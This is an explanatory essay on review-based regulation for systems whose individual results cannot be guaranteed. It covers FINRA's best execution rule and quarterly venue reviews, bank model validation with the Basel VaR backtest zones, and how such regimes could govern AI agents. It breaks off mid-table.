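# Review and audit requirements for systems whose individual outputs cannot be guaranteed

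## Why would a regulator check the review instead of each result?

A review regime is a set of rules for work that nobody can promise to get right every time. It requires a firm to write down how it does the work, keep records, periodically compare its results with what it could have achieved, fix any problems this reveals, and let outsiders examine all of this. US stockbrokers work under such a regime when they fill customers' orders, as do banks when they rely on statistical models. Meat plants and chemical plants have their own versions. The same approach could also be used to govern AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little human approval.

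Although customers care about results, regulators in these fields spend much of their effort checking whether a firm examined its own results properly, and less checking whether any particular result was good. They do this because of what the firm promised and because a single result reveals little.

### Outcome duties and diligence duties

An outcome duty is a legal duty to achieve a stated result, and a firm that misses the result breaches the duty however hard it tried. A diligence duty is a legal duty to take reasonable care towards a result, so a firm can meet it even when the result is bad. UNIDROIT (2004), an intergovernmental institute that drafts model rules for international contracts, illustrates the difference with two distributors. One promises 15,000 sales in a year and makes 13,000, so it has clearly failed to meet its duty. The other promises its best efforts to expand sales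 without naming a number, so it must provide the advertising, customer visits and service that a reasonable firm in its position would. A later edition of the rules, UNIDROIT (2016), keeps both definitions.

Suppose two stockbrokers each have a customer who wants to buy 500 shares when the best quoted price is $20.00. The first broker compares trading venues every quarter and sends the order to the one with the best record for orders of that kind, but another buyer takes the shares first and the customer pays $20.03. The second broker has sent every order to the same venue for years without looking at any other, but the price happens to dip as the order arrives and the customer pays $19.98. The first broker would breach an outcome duty to match the best quote but meet a diligence duty, while the second would meet the outcome duty but breach the diligence duty.

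US brokers owe a duty of diligence under a rule known as best execution. FINRA's *Best Execution* (2026), a notice from the brokers' self-regulatory body, describes "reasonable diligence" as depending on the facts and circumstances. It treats a broker as violating the duty if the broker passes all its orders to another broker without doing its own review of how well they were filled, and it does not include bad prices in its description of the violation.

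American trust law takes a similar approach to trustees, who invest other people's money. The official comment in Colorado Revised Statutes' *Reviewing compliance* says that "Trustees are not insurers." Under the New Hampshire General Court's *Reviewing Compliance*, a section of that state's trust code, a court judges trustees by their conduct rather than the return, and trailing a financial index is not evidence of a breach.

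Whether a party owes a result or only diligence depends a good deal on risk. UNIDROIT reasons that nobody can expect a space agency whose past launches failed 22% of the time to guarantee orbit, so the agency owes only the diligence that current technology calls for. By contrast, a seller who promises 20 tons of steel on 30 June must deliver it. The contract's wording, the price and the customer's influence on the result also matter. An unusually high price may point to a guarantee, while a firm that trains another company's engineers cannot promise that they will pay attention.

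The line between a duty to use best efforts and a duty to achieve a result is not sharp. A repair firm may owe best efforts on the repair as a whole and a definite result on replacing certain parts. The International Court of Justice, in a 2025 opinion on climate change, called the distinction useful but not necessarily impermeable. A duty to use best efforts can also be demanding, because the law expects more of a specialist whom the customer chose for its expertise than of an ordinary firm.

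### Why one result is weak evidence of care

Suppose, with invented figures, that careful brokers get a poor price on 5% of orders and careless brokers on 15%, and that one broker in ten is careless. A regulator picks a broker at random, checks one order and finds a poor price. Out of 1,000 brokers, 100 are careless, and 15 of those would fail the check, as would 45 of the 900 careful brokers. The chance that this broker is careless is therefore 15 in 60, or 25%, and a regulator who fined on that evidence would punish three careful brokers for each careless one. Finding a good price would lower the chance of carelessness only from 10% to about 9%.

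This kind of noise averages out. Over 1,000 orders, the careful broker should have about 50 poor prices and the careless one about 150. Chance would hardly ever close that gap, provided the orders are alike and the luck on one doesn't affect the next.

Averaging does not solve the problem of what to compare a price with, though. A price is poor only relative to an alternative, and usually nobody saw the alternative. The order went to one venue, so the price another venue would have given for the same order at the same instant has to be estimated. Whoever picks the benchmark, the alternative result used to judge the actual one, has some influence over the verdict.

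Rare harms are even harder to regulate by checking results. A chemical plant that has gone ten years without an explosion may be well run or may have been lucky, and its accident record looks the same either way. Failures also happen in well-run systems. When the past failure rate is 22%, losing a satellite does not prove that anyone at the space agency was negligent.

### Rules on technology, performance and management

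A regulator can still judge results in bulk, and this is often the better plan where bulk results are easy to measure. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, explain when it is not. They divide a firm's activity into planning, acting and output, and sort rules by the stage at which they intervene. A technology rule applies to the acting stage and specifies the equipment or steps the firm must use. A performance rule applies to the output stage. It sets a level, such as a limit on workers' exposure to a chemical, and lets the firm choose how to meet it. A management rule applies to the planning stage. It requires the firm to study its own hazards, choose its own controls, and monitor and correct them to serve a public goal.

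The choice between performance, technology and management rules depends on how much it costs the government to measure the output and how much the firms differ. If measurement is inexpensive, performance rules work, and they are generally better than technology rules because each firm can look for the least costly method. If firms operate in much the same way and their technology is stable, a regulator can identify good practice and require it. The case for management rules is strongest when measurement is expensive and the firms differ from one another or keep changing.

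Meat is difficult to regulate by checking each product. Inspectors used to look at carcasses and smell them, which does not detect microbes. Laboratory tests do, but contamination varies within a single lot, and perishable meat sometimes has to ship before the results come back. Plants also differ widely in what they make, from ground beef to meat-topped pizza. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture therefore required meat and poultry plants to analyse and control their own hazards, under a system called HACCP (Hazards Analysis and Critical Control Points). It also set performance standards for *E. coli* and *Salmonella*, which shows that a regulator can combine different types of rule.

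Firms know more than inspectors about what could go wrong in their own buildings. Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that this knowledge, which is the reason to let firms choose their own controls, also lets them hide things. If a plan leaves out a hazard that only an insider would recognise, an inspector will probably miss it.

### The parts of a review regime

A full regime has seven parts. The order matters, since each is of little use without those before it.

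1. A standard of care, such as the broker's reasonable diligence. It fixes what the effort is for and how much is enough. Without it a reviewer has nothing to hold the firm's conduct against.
2. Written procedures, in which the firm turns the general standard into steps of its own. A meat plant must analyse its process stage by stage, identify the points where it can control a hazard, and set a limit for each. An inspector can then check the plant against its own plan.
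3. Records. These allow somebody who was not there to find out what happened.
4. Periodic review. A firm can follow a bad procedure faithfully for years, and only a look at the results will reveal it. US chemical safety rules require firms to certify their operating procedures every year and audit compliance every three. Brokers that do not review every order must review at least quarterly.
5. A duty to correct. When a reading at a meat plant passes its limit, the plant must find and remove the cause, prevent a repeat, and keep the affected product off the market.
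6. Outside examination, by a government inspector or a private auditor, because a firm that marks its own work has every reason to mark it generously.
7. A penalty for not reviewing.

Requiring firms to look for faults is not redundant when the law already punishes failure to correct them, because a duty to act on findings can discourage firms from looking. In Coglianese and Lazer's account, a firm left alone studies its own operations only if E(M), the payoff it expects from acting on the findings, is larger than C, the cost of the study. In their example, a firm sees a 10% chance of discovering a saving of $1 million and otherwise expects to gain nothing, so E(M) is $100,000. If the regulator forces firms to act on whatever they find, and there is also a 10% chance of finding a measure that benefits only the public and costs the firm $2 million, E(M) drops to minus $100,000 and the firm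 does better not to look.

A duty to correct faults can thus, by itself, discourage the review that would find them. To restore the incentive, the expected penalty for not reviewing must exceed C − E(M). If the study costs $50,000, for example, the expected penalty must exceed $150,000. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught, so even a fine of $1 million would work only if the regulator caught more than 15% of the firms that skipped the study.

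Some regimes deliberately require only some of the steps. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan reductions but not to carry out the plans, on the theory that many will do so once they see the savings.

### Strict liability

The main alternative is strict liability, which does without most of this apparatus. A firm pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. States already impose strict liability on private firms for specific hazardous activities, as the International Court of Justice noted in the opinion the United Nations circulated.

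There is a good case for making a firm pay for every poor result, whether or not it was at fault. No court has to decide what reasonable care would have been, and the injured customer receives compensation, which a fine for poor reviewing does not provide. Noisy results also do much less damage, because payment is not a finding of fault. If each poor price costs a customer $10, then over 1,000 orders the careful broker in the earlier example pays out about $500 and the careless one about $1,500. The careless broker can save $1,000 by taking care, so it will do so if care costs less than that. It can use any method it likes, including ones no rule-writer would have thought of. It also has a reason to turn away business that it cannot do safely. A diligence duty gives it less reason to do so, since careful conduct is enough to satisfy the duty.

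Diligence duties also carry the risk that documentation will come to substitute for real judgment. Montagnani and Passador (2026) warn of this in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0*, where they discuss company directors and the European Union's AI Act. A firm that is liable for harm regardless of its diligence cannot avoid paying by producing good documentation.

Strict liability works only if somebody notices the loss, traces it and collects. A customer who overpaid by three cents a share seldom knows it. Coglianese and Lazer point out that contaminated food is hard to trace to a particular plant, and that liability alone is sometimes inadequate, especially for pollution. A firm with few assets has little reason to fear damages it could never pay. The law would also still need a benchmark for which results count as losses. And where even careful firms often fail, strict liability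 turns the firm into an insurer, which charges for the risk. The space agency would add 22% of the price of a lost satellite to every launch.

Strict liability seems to work best where the harm is obvious and the firm can afford to pay for it. Review regimes are more useful where losses are small and scattered, or too large for anyone to compensate. A legislature can use both, and a firm that has to pay compensation has more reason to take its own reviews seriously.

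### AI agents

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that uses tools to carry out multistep tasks, with little or no human approval of each step. The deployer is the firm that uses the agent to serve its customers or staff, whether or not the firm built the model. For example, a shop might deploy an agent to handle refunds. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order, checks the returns policy, issues or declines the refund, and writes a reply.

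No deployer can promise that every such run will end well. Customers can write anything, including messages with missing or false facts, so nobody can test every possible message in advance. The model computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same message can lead to a refund one time and a refusal another. A deployer can often make the software pick the most probable fragment every time, which makes the answers repeatable, but they can still be wrong. When the model's developer releases a new version or the shop changes its order database, the earlier test results no longer describe the system in use.

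Longer tasks are more likely to fail. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and no later step repairs an earlier mistake, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, a 20-step task succeeds about 82% of the time and a 50-step task about 61%. Real agents do not follow this formula exactly, because they sometimes repair their mistakes and may also become less reliable as a task goes on.

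*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) extends the argument for management rules to AI in general, with agents as one of many examples. AI tools differ widely in design and use, they keep changing, and the outputs that matter are often too numerous or too ill-defined for an outside regulator to monitor. Coglianese and Crum assume that AI tools will make mistakes, and would ask how serious those are compared with the mistakes of the people who do the work now.

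They allow performance tests for narrow tasks, so a car's AI-assisted brakes can take the same test as any other brakes. That exception may be wide for agents. Microbes leave no log, but a deployer can record every refund its agent issues, and a second program can spot one above the policy limit within seconds. A regulator could set a maximum rate for such errors and measure it. It is harder to judge whether the agent was right to believe a customer who said the parcel never came, because the log alone will not show that.

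## How does the best execution rule work for stockbrokers?

US brokers have owed their customers best execution under a written rule since 1 May 1968. The current text, FINRA's *5310. Best Execution and Interpositioning*, sets a general standard of diligence. Supplementary paragraph .09 describes the periodic review a broker must carry out if it does not check every order.

### Where the duty comes from

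A broker that buys shares for a customer acts as the customer's agent, and the common law requires agents to be loyal to the people they act for. FINRA's *Guidance on Best Execution Obligations in Equity, Options and Fixed Income Markets*, issued in 2015, traces best execution partly to that duty of loyalty. An agent with this duty must also take reasonable care to get the customer the most advantageous terms. FINRA's predecessor put the principle into a written interpretation in 1968. Courts and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the stock market, have also read the duty into the laws against securities fraud.

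Agency law does not fully explain the duty, because the duty also applies when the broker sells the customer shares from its own inventory and is therefore the other party to the trade. A federal appeals court held in 1998 that the duty "does not dissolve" in that situation, and Rule 5310 applies whether the broker acts as the customer's agent or trades from its own inventory. The rule does not cover whether the broker's commission is fair, which FINRA regulates separately.

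### Reasonable diligence

Rule 5310 requires a broker to use reasonable diligence to find the best market for a security and to trade there, so that the customer's price is "as favorable as possible under prevailing market conditions." On its own, the part about the price would read like an outcome duty. The words "reasonable diligence" make it a diligence duty, and the rule lists five factors for judging whether a broker has met it:

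- the character of the market for the security, including its price, its volatility and how easily people can trade it
- the size and type of the transaction
- the number of markets the broker checked
- how accessible the quoted price was
- the terms and conditions of the customer's order

Only the number of markets checked measures the broker's effort. The other four factors describe the situation, which helps determine how much effort was reasonable.

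Software can compare many venues almost instantly for a heavily traded share, but a bond may not have traded for weeks and may have no quoted price. When there are no quotes, the broker needs a written procedure for finding the best market and must document that it followed the procedure. The broker might look at past trades in the same bond or ask other firms for a price. FINRA accepts that asking several firms can hurt the customer, for example by causing delay, so checking more markets is not always more diligent.

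The standard also depends on how the broker trades for itself. If a firm pays for fast data feeds from individual exchanges and uses them for its own trading, FINRA expects it to use them for customers' orders too. FINRA suggests that firms consider what procedures they would use to make the same trade for their own accounts.

A broker cannot excuse a bad price by saying that its order desk was understaffed or that it sent the order through another firm to return a favour. It also may not put a middleman between the customer and the best market if this makes the result worse, a practice known as interpositioning. If a customer picks the venue without prompting, the broker doesn't have to look for a better one and only has to carry out the order promptly and on the customer's terms.

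Angel (2026), in *Modernizing FINRA's Best Execution Guidance*, says that many jurisdictions have copied the American approach, and cites the EU, UK and Canadian versions. Angel is a finance professor who has also consulted for brokers and exchanges. The EU's version, Article 27 of the directive known as MiFID II, requires firms to take "all sufficient steps" to obtain the best possible result, and the UK kept that wording when it left the EU. Like reasonable diligence, this is a duty about the steps a firm takes, though it sounds stricter. Angel sees scope as the main difference, because the foreign rules cover customers' orders in general while Rule 5310 covers only securities.

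### The quarterly review

A broker that routes orders automatically can check the quality of every order, which FINRA calls order-by-order review. Otherwise it must have procedures for a "regular and rigorous review" of its results at least once a quarter. Some firms have decided that their business needs more frequent reviews, and FINRA found that most of these firms review monthly. The equivalent rule for municipal bonds requires only an annual review, according to Angel.

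The broker has to break the review down by security and by type of order, because an overall average can hide a problem. A market order is an instruction to trade now at the best price available, while a limit order sets the worst price the customer will accept. One venue might give excellent prices on market orders but seldom fill limit orders. A broker that averaged the two together could send both to the wrong venue.

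The broker must also compare its results with what it could have got at other venues, including new ones and ones it is not connected to. Reviewing only the venues it already uses is a violation, since a broker with one bad venue would have nothing to compare it with. In one of FINRA's examples, a firm trades bonds on Platform A, while Platform B, which it is not connected to, consistently offers better prices for the same bonds. FINRA concludes that the firm's analysis would probably lead it to connect to Platform B, although price is not always decisive.

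Paragraph .09 lists eight factors to consider when comparing venues. The first two are how often and by how much customers get a better price than the best quote, and how often and by how much they get a worse one. Others include the likelihood that a limit order will trade, the speed and size of the trade, transaction costs, and the customer's needs and expectations.

The last item on the list is any arrangement that gives the broker a financial interest in where the order goes, such as payment for order flow, in which a trading firm pays the broker for sending it orders. The SEC does not treat these payments as violations in themselves. But a broker that accepts them must take particular care to check whether customers could get better prices elsewhere, and it may not count the payment as a reason to choose that firm.

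FINRA assigns no weights to the eight items, so a broker has to decide how much faster an execution must be to justify a worse price. If the broker finds material differences between venues, it must either change where it sends orders or justify not doing so.

### Price improvement and the national best quote

The usual benchmark for a stock trade is the national best bid and offer, or NBBO. The best bid is the highest price anyone is publicly offering to pay, and the best offer is the lowest price at which anyone is publicly offering to sell. If the best offer is $20.00 and a customer buys at $19.99, the customer has received price improvement of one cent a share. Buying at $20.01 would be "disimprovement" of one cent a share.

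In FINRA's example, one venue improves on the quote by $0.0005 a share, and another could improve on it by $0.025, fifty times as much. A broker using the first venue should take this difference into account.

The NBBO is convenient, but Angel calls it a flawed benchmark because it reflects only quotes for at least a "round lot," which is typically 100 shares. Nearly half of the trades on US exchanges are now for smaller amounts, and better prices are often available for those. The best quote also cannot tell a broker what a large order should cost. In Angel's example, sellers are publicly offering 10 shares at $10.00, 100 at $10.01, 500 at $10.02 and 10,000 at $10.03. The national best offer is therefore $10.01. Angel proposes to use instead the average price of buying the whole order from the sellers on display:

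| Shares bought | Average displayed price | Compared with the $10.01 best offer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $10.00 | 1 cent better |
| 50 | $10.008 | 0.2 cents better |
| 100 | $10.009 | 0.1 cents better |
| 500 | $10.0176 | 0.76 cents worse |
| 1,000 | $10.0227 | 1.27 cents worse |

Suppose a customer buys five shares at $10.005 when the NBBO offer is $10.01 and another offer shows ten shares at $10.00. The broker has beaten the NBBO by half a cent a share, but the customer has paid half a cent a share more than the $10.00 offer. A broker buying 1,000 shares at $10.02 would look bad against the NBBO, even though it beat the displayed price for an order of that size.

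Angel's benchmark seems clearly better for small orders, and a computer can calculate it easily. But it requires data on more than the best quote, and the public feed doesn't yet supply that data. Angel would let brokers use the best data they have until the feed does.

### A worked example

Suppose that in one quarter a broker sends Venue A 5,000 market orders, each for 200 shares of the same stock. Customers get an average price improvement of 0.8 cents a share, or $8,000 on the 1,000,000 shares. Orders of the same type in the same stock average 1.1 cents at a rival, Venue B. At that rate the broker's customers would have received $11,000, so using Venue A seems to have cost them $3,000.

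On a 200-share order the gap is 60 cents. Customers are unlikely to notice it, and those at both venues did better than the national best quote on average. An expert looking at a single order would not find it either, because nobody knows what price the other venue would have given and price improvement varies by much more than 0.3 cents from order to order. If price improvement at each venue follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one cent, a randomly chosen order at Venue A will beat a randomly chosen order at Venue B about 42% of the time. Over 5,000 orders at each venue, however, chance would typically shift the difference between the averages by only about 0.02 cents, so a gap of 0.3 cents is far too large to be luck.

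Venue B's average could still be misleading. It comes from other brokers' customers, whose orders may be easier to fill because they are smaller or arrive at calmer times of day. More data of the same kind would not fix that, but the broker could compare only orders of similar size and timing, or send a random sample of its own orders to Venue B for a few weeks.

SIFMA, the brokers' trade association, does not want such tests to become compulsory. In a comment letter to the SEC, *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026), it argues that a firm should not have to send customers' orders to a venue merely to support a decision not to connect to it. That is reasonable for a venue with almost no trading, but a small trial seems a modest requirement when a large rival venue appears to be 0.3 cents better.

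If the gap proves real and the broker considers it material, the broker must send the orders to Venue B or justify staying with Venue A. Paragraph .09 does not define "material." A good justification might be that Venue B is much slower, or that it charges an extra 0.3 cents a share which the broker passes on to customers, leaving them no better off. If the broker pays the fee itself, the argument is weaker, because FINRA has told firms not to let a venue's fees unduly influence where they send orders. A payment of 0.2 cents a share from Venue A to the broker would not justify staying there, though it may well be why the broker sent the orders there.

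Paragraph .09 does not require the broker to repay the $3,000. The review is meant to improve the next quarter's trades. But FINRA does penalise brokers for neglecting the review. For example, the online broker Tastytrade will pay $850,000 to settle FINRA's claims that it failed to properly review the quality of its customers' stock trades, according to Law360's *FINRA Fines Tastytrade Over Best Execution Rule Compliance*.

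### When a quarterly review is not enough

A broker may fill a customer's order from its own inventory, which the industry calls internalizing the order. In its 2015 guidance, FINRA allows periodic review of the broker's initial decision whether to send orders elsewhere and of the orders it does send elsewhere, but requires order-by-order review of the orders it fills itself. Read without the guidance, paragraph .09 seems to let internalizing firms rely on periodic review for those orders too.

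The reason is conflict of interest. In the worked example, the broker gains nothing directly from the poor prices at Venue A, unless Venue A is paying it. But when a broker sells from its own inventory, it keeps every extra cent the customer pays. It also chooses which orders to fill itself, and can see the market when it does. It could fill the orders on which it expects the largest profit and still report a respectable quarterly average, because the average also includes the customers it treated well.

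Large orders are the other exception. FINRA warns that periodic review alone "may not satisfy" the duty for them, because they often need more judgment about when to trade and how much of the broker's own capital to commit. In Angel's table, buying 1,000 shares uses up the cheapest offers, and an order for 500,000 shares would be many times larger than all the offers on display. A broker would normally split up such an order and trade gradually, to try to hide that a large buyer is in the market.

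Averages also work less well for large orders, because large orders are fewer, differ more from one another, and involve more money. One cent a share is worth $2 on an order for 200 shares and $5,000 on an order for 500,000. A possible loss of $5,000 is worth paying someone to review, and the reviewer will learn more from the trader's choices on that order than from a comparison with other people's trades.

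The SEC has said that a broker handling a large volume of small orders does not necessarily have to decide individually where to send each one. FINRA noted in 2015 that technology was making order-by-order review possible for a growing range of orders. The case for quarterly averages therefore rests partly on the cost of checking each order, which has been falling.

### Sending orders through another broker

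Many brokers pass their customers' orders to another firm to execute. Under FINRA's rule, these brokers keep their duty of best execution, and the firm that receives the orders takes on a duty of its own. A broker with a long-term contract to send orders to one firm still has to review the results.

A broker can rely on the executing firm's regular and rigorous review, rather than repeat all the work, if the executing firm fully discloses the statistical results and the reasoning behind the review. The broker must also periodically examine the results and how the executing firm conducts the review.

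A small broker that relies on the executing firm's review doesn't need its own statistics department, but it still needs somebody who can understand that firm's statistics. The executing firm chooses which rivals to compare itself with and how to group the orders. A broker that read only the conclusion could miss that the comparison left out an important rival.

### Public reports

A broker can measure its own trades, but it needs outside data to learn how well a venue executes other people's. SEC Rule 605 makes some of this data public by requiring trading venues and brokers to publish statistics on how well they execute orders in listed stocks. Venues publish theirs monthly. Rule 606 requires brokers to report publicly where they send orders. The 1.1-cent figure for Venue B in the example could come from a Rule 605 report.

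Rule 605 reports do not cover options or "not held" orders, for which the customer has given the broker discretion over time and price. The public reports under Rule 606 also exclude not held orders, although customers can request a report on their own orders. Such discretion is normal for pension funds and other large investors. But FINRA has found brokers putting blanket clauses into account agreements, including some with retail customers, that classify some or all of the customer's orders as not held. SEC guidance on Rule 606 bases the classification on what the customer reasonably expects, so such a clause should not be enough to remove a small order from the routing reports. Still, a firm that mislabelled its orders would make its public record less complete, and an outsider would have trouble noticing.

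### The trade-through rule

Rule 611, which the SEC adopted in 2005, requires trading venues to have policies that prevent trade-throughs. A trade-through happens when one market executes an order at a worse price than the best one displayed at another. For example, if one exchange is offering shares at $20.00, another venue generally may not sell them to a customer at $20.02. The rule protects only the best automated quote on each exchange, and only for round lots, so it doesn't cover small "odd lots" or stocks that trade off the exchanges.

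The SEC has said that Rule 611 "undergirds" the duty of best execution, but both the SEC and FINRA have said that obtaining the best quote may not be enough to satisfy that duty. Rule 611 would not help in the worked example, because both venues usually beat the best quote. The rule catches a bad price on a single trade, while the quarterly review is designed to find a venue that is slightly worse on thousands of trades.

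On 11 June 2026 the SEC voted unanimously to propose scrapping Rule 611, which it said had added cost and complexity and was no longer necessary (Gillison, 2026, *Wall Street regulator proposes to scrap ‘order protection rule’*). Because the rule bars trading venues from ignoring a protected quote, firms may have to connect to every exchange that displays one, even a small exchange they would otherwise avoid. The SEC also argues that best execution no longer needs the rule as a backstop, because markets are automated and closely linked, investors can see prices and execution statistics, and brokers would still owe the duty without it.

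Opponents of repeal doubt that the best execution duty is enough on its own. Americans for Financial Reform says in *AFREF Opposes SEC Effort to Gut “Best Execution” Stock Pricing Rules* (2026) that the existing rules save investors billions of dollars a year. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, told the SEC that repeal would save only about $250,000 a day in compliance costs, according to a Chinese financial news report, 中财网's *华尔街巨头Citadel反对SEC废除股票最佳执行规则* (2026). That comes to roughly $63 million a year. Citadel also expects that repeal would lead brokers to bypass the exchanges more often, leaving traders with less reason to post competitive prices there. It would rather keep the rule but protect only the quotes of exchanges with a minimum trading volume.

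The figures of billions and $63 million are not directly comparable, because investors would lose the full benefit of the rule only if prices returned to what they would be with no protection at all. The SEC expects competition and the best execution duty to prevent that. The loss to investors would depend largely on how many trades happened at worse prices once venues were free to allow them.

SIFMA worries that the NBBO, which would remain the benchmark for best execution after repeal, could include quotes that a broker cannot practically reach, for instance because an exchange delays incoming orders or charges very high fees. Examiners might then presume that every trade at a worse price than the NBBO is a failure and make the broker justify each one afterwards. The diligence duty would begin to work like an outcome duty, with a benchmark that no broker could reliably meet.

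SIFMA therefore wants the SEC and FINRA to confirm that best execution remains "process-oriented." A broker would document which venues it uses and why, and examiners would judge individual trades as consequences of that choice. SIFMA represents the firms that would have to do the justifying, but its point about unreachable quotes is fair. But under its proposal, firms could use a well-written policy for choosing venues to excuse results that nobody had looked at closely. SIFMA says it does not want a licence to ignore better prices, and it accepts that firms should review their choices periodically.

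The SEC does not appear to have taken a final vote. *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms* (Lyudvig, 2026) reported in October that the changes could come in early 2027. An SEC official said Rule 611 would likely end in the first quarter, according to the investor newsletter *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (Gayed, 2026).

### Notice 26-15

FINRA responded to the SEC's plan in July 2026 with Regulatory Notice 26-15, a long list of questions about how to update its guidance. The notice proposes no change to the text of Rule 5310 (Sidley, *"FINRA Forward" Turns its Focus to Best Execution*, 2026), but several of the questions concern what counts as a review.

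One question is whether to create safe harbours, conditions that guarantee compliance for any broker that meets them. FINRA suggests some possibilities, including trades that follow a documented method of regular and rigorous review, and large orders that meet a set benchmark. A safe harbour would give brokers the certainty SIFMA wants. However, if brokers only had to follow a documented review method, good documentation could become a complete defence. A benchmark for large orders would protect any broker whose result was good enough, so the choice of benchmark would matter a great deal, and brokers would have little reason to do better than it.

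FINRA also asks whether a smart order router, software that uses current prices and past results to decide where to send each order, could count as order-by-order review. The router evaluates every order individually, but it does so before the trade, whereas a review normally examines what happened afterwards. If the router relied on an outdated estimate of how often Venue B fills orders, it would make the same mistake on every order, and each decision would look correct by its own calculations. A periodic comparison of actual results could reveal the error. FINRA raises the possibility of requiring one, either alongside order-by-order review or instead of it.

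In the notice, FINRA also asks whether brokers should still have to review every order they fill from their own inventory. If it dropped that requirement, it would need another way to deal with the conflict of interest, and it requests suggestions. It asks whether an average price over a short period might sometimes be a more suitable benchmark than the NBBO.

FINRA also briefly asks whether brokers use AI to handle, route or execute orders, whether they plan to, and whether they need specific guidance. It already holds that its rules apply to AI as they do to any other technology, so a broker that let an AI system choose venues would still owe the customer reasonable diligence. Applying this kind of review to AI agents outside finance raises further problems, starting with what to use in place of the NBBO.

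The comment period closed on 25 September 2026, and by late November FINRA had received 392 comments, many of them anonymous. Douro Labs (2026) asked for guidance on shares that trade as digital tokens on a blockchain. In *Request for Comment on Best Execution*, Sweckard (2026), a retail investor, complained about the automatic price limits that brokers apply before sending an order to market. In fast markets, Sweckard wrote, these limits can reset a customer's order to a price at which it cannot trade, even when the customer is trying to get out of a risky position. Price improvement statistics cover only orders that traded, so a broker would have to review failed orders to find this problem.

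## How do banks review models that are expected to be wrong sometimes?

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, to value investments and to estimate how much they could lose on a bad trading day, and nobody expects these models to be right every time. A bank can often check a forecast by waiting to see what happens, whereas a broker reviewing its trades has to estimate what price another venue would have given.

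*Guidance on Model Risk Management*, or SR 11-7, was the main US text on managing model errors from 2011 to April 2026. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, issued it jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Its replacement is less demanding of banks and does not cover the kind of AI that agents run on.

### Validation under SR 11-7

SR 11-7 defines a model as a method that uses theories and assumptions to turn data into quantitative estimates. A model may contain errors, or someone may use a sound model for the wrong purpose, such as applying a model of home loans to small businesses. The guidance asked banks to keep an inventory of the models they were using, developing or had recently retired, so that reviewers would know which models existed.

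The guiding principle for reviewing bank models is "effective challenge," which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get them fixed. The Federal Reserve says this depends on reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the trading desk's profits has the wrong incentives, and a junior analyst who spots a flaw may lack the influence to get it corrected. The 2011 guidance suggested linking reviewers' pay to the quality of their reviews, according to *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a comparison of the old and new guidance by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell.

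Banks do much of this challenge through model validation, in which people independent of a model's builders check that the model is sound and works as intended. The builders can do some of the testing, but an independent party must then review that work critically and do further checks. Banks also need to validate models they buy from vendors.

Suppose a bank's model predicts that 2% of 10,000 borrowers will default within a year. Validating it would involve three kinds of work:

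- Evaluating conceptual soundness. The validators examine the design, the data and the evidence behind each choice, for instance why the model uses borrowers' income but not their savings.
- Ongoing monitoring. They check whether the bank still uses the model as intended, and whether its customers or the economy have changed. They may also compare the model's estimates with those of another model.
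- Outcomes analysis. They compare the predictions with what happened. If the model predicted 200 defaults and there were 340, it may need repair.

The bank sets limits in advance on how much error it will accept, which makes it harder to explain away a bad result later. If the results consistently fall outside those limits, the bank should adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model.

The validators would still have to work out whether the 340 defaults mean the model was faulty or the year was unusually bad. If borrowers defaulted independently, luck would rarely shift the total by more than about 40, but a recession can push many borrowers into default together.

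Under SR 11-7, banks were to review every model at least once a year. The Federal Reserve considered validation an important check in good times, when estimates of risk can become too optimistic and recent data may contain few bad events. If a bank lacked the data to test a model properly, its senior managers were supposed to know, and the bank might restrict the model's use or add a safety margin to its estimates.

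### The Basel backtest

Outcomes analysis can be more exact for models of trading losses, because they make a new prediction every day. The usual prediction is value-at-risk, or VaR. If a bank's one-day VaR at the 99% level is $10 million, the bank has an estimated 1% chance of losing more than $10 million that day. Regulators call a day when the loss exceeds the VaR an exception. Over 250 trading days, or about a year, a correct model should have about 2.5 exceptions.

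The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, sets international standards that national regulators write into their own rules. Its *Internal models approach* includes a chapter on backtesting, which compares a model's past predictions with actual results. The chapter places a bank in the green zone if it had zero to four exceptions in the past 250 trading days, the amber zone if it had five to nine, and the red zone if it had ten or more.

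These boundaries come from the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of seeing an event *k* times in a fixed number of independent trials. With 250 days and a 1% chance of an exception on each, the chance of exactly *k* exceptions is

P(*k*) = C(250, *k*) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* days out of 250. There is only one way to have no exceptions, so P(0) is 0.99²⁵⁰, or 8.1%. A single exception could fall on any of the 250 days, so P(1) is 250 × 0.01 × 0.99²⁴⁹, or 20.5%. The rest follow in the same way:

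| Exceptions | Chance if the model is correct | Zone | Multiplier | Capital if average risk is $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1% | Green | 1.50 | $150 million |
| 1 | 20.5% | Green | 1.50 | $150 million |
| 2 | 25.7% | Green | 1.50 | $150 million |
| 3 | 21.5% | Green | 1.50 | $150 million |
| 4 | 13.4% | Green | 1.50 | $150 million |
| 5 | 6.7% | Amber | 1.70 | $170 million |
| 6 | 2.7% | Amber | 1.76 | $176 million |
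| 7 | 1.0% | Amber | 1.83 | $183 million |
| 8 | 0.3% | Amber | 1.88 | $188 million |
| 9 | 0.1% | Amber | 1.92 | $192 million |
| 10 or more | 0.03% | Red | 2.00 | $200 million |

A bank with a correct model has a 10.8% chance of five or more exceptions in a year, so it would leave the green zone about one year in nine. The chance of ten or more is 0.025%, so it would reach the red zone only about once in 4,000 years.

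### Why there are three zones

The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* shows that no single pass mark works well, though one would be simpler. It calculates how often inaccurate models would have each number of exceptions. "Coverage" here is the share of days on which the loss stays within the VaR, and it should be 99%.

| True coverage | Expected exceptions | Chance of green | Chance of amber | Chance of red |
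|---|---|---|---|---|
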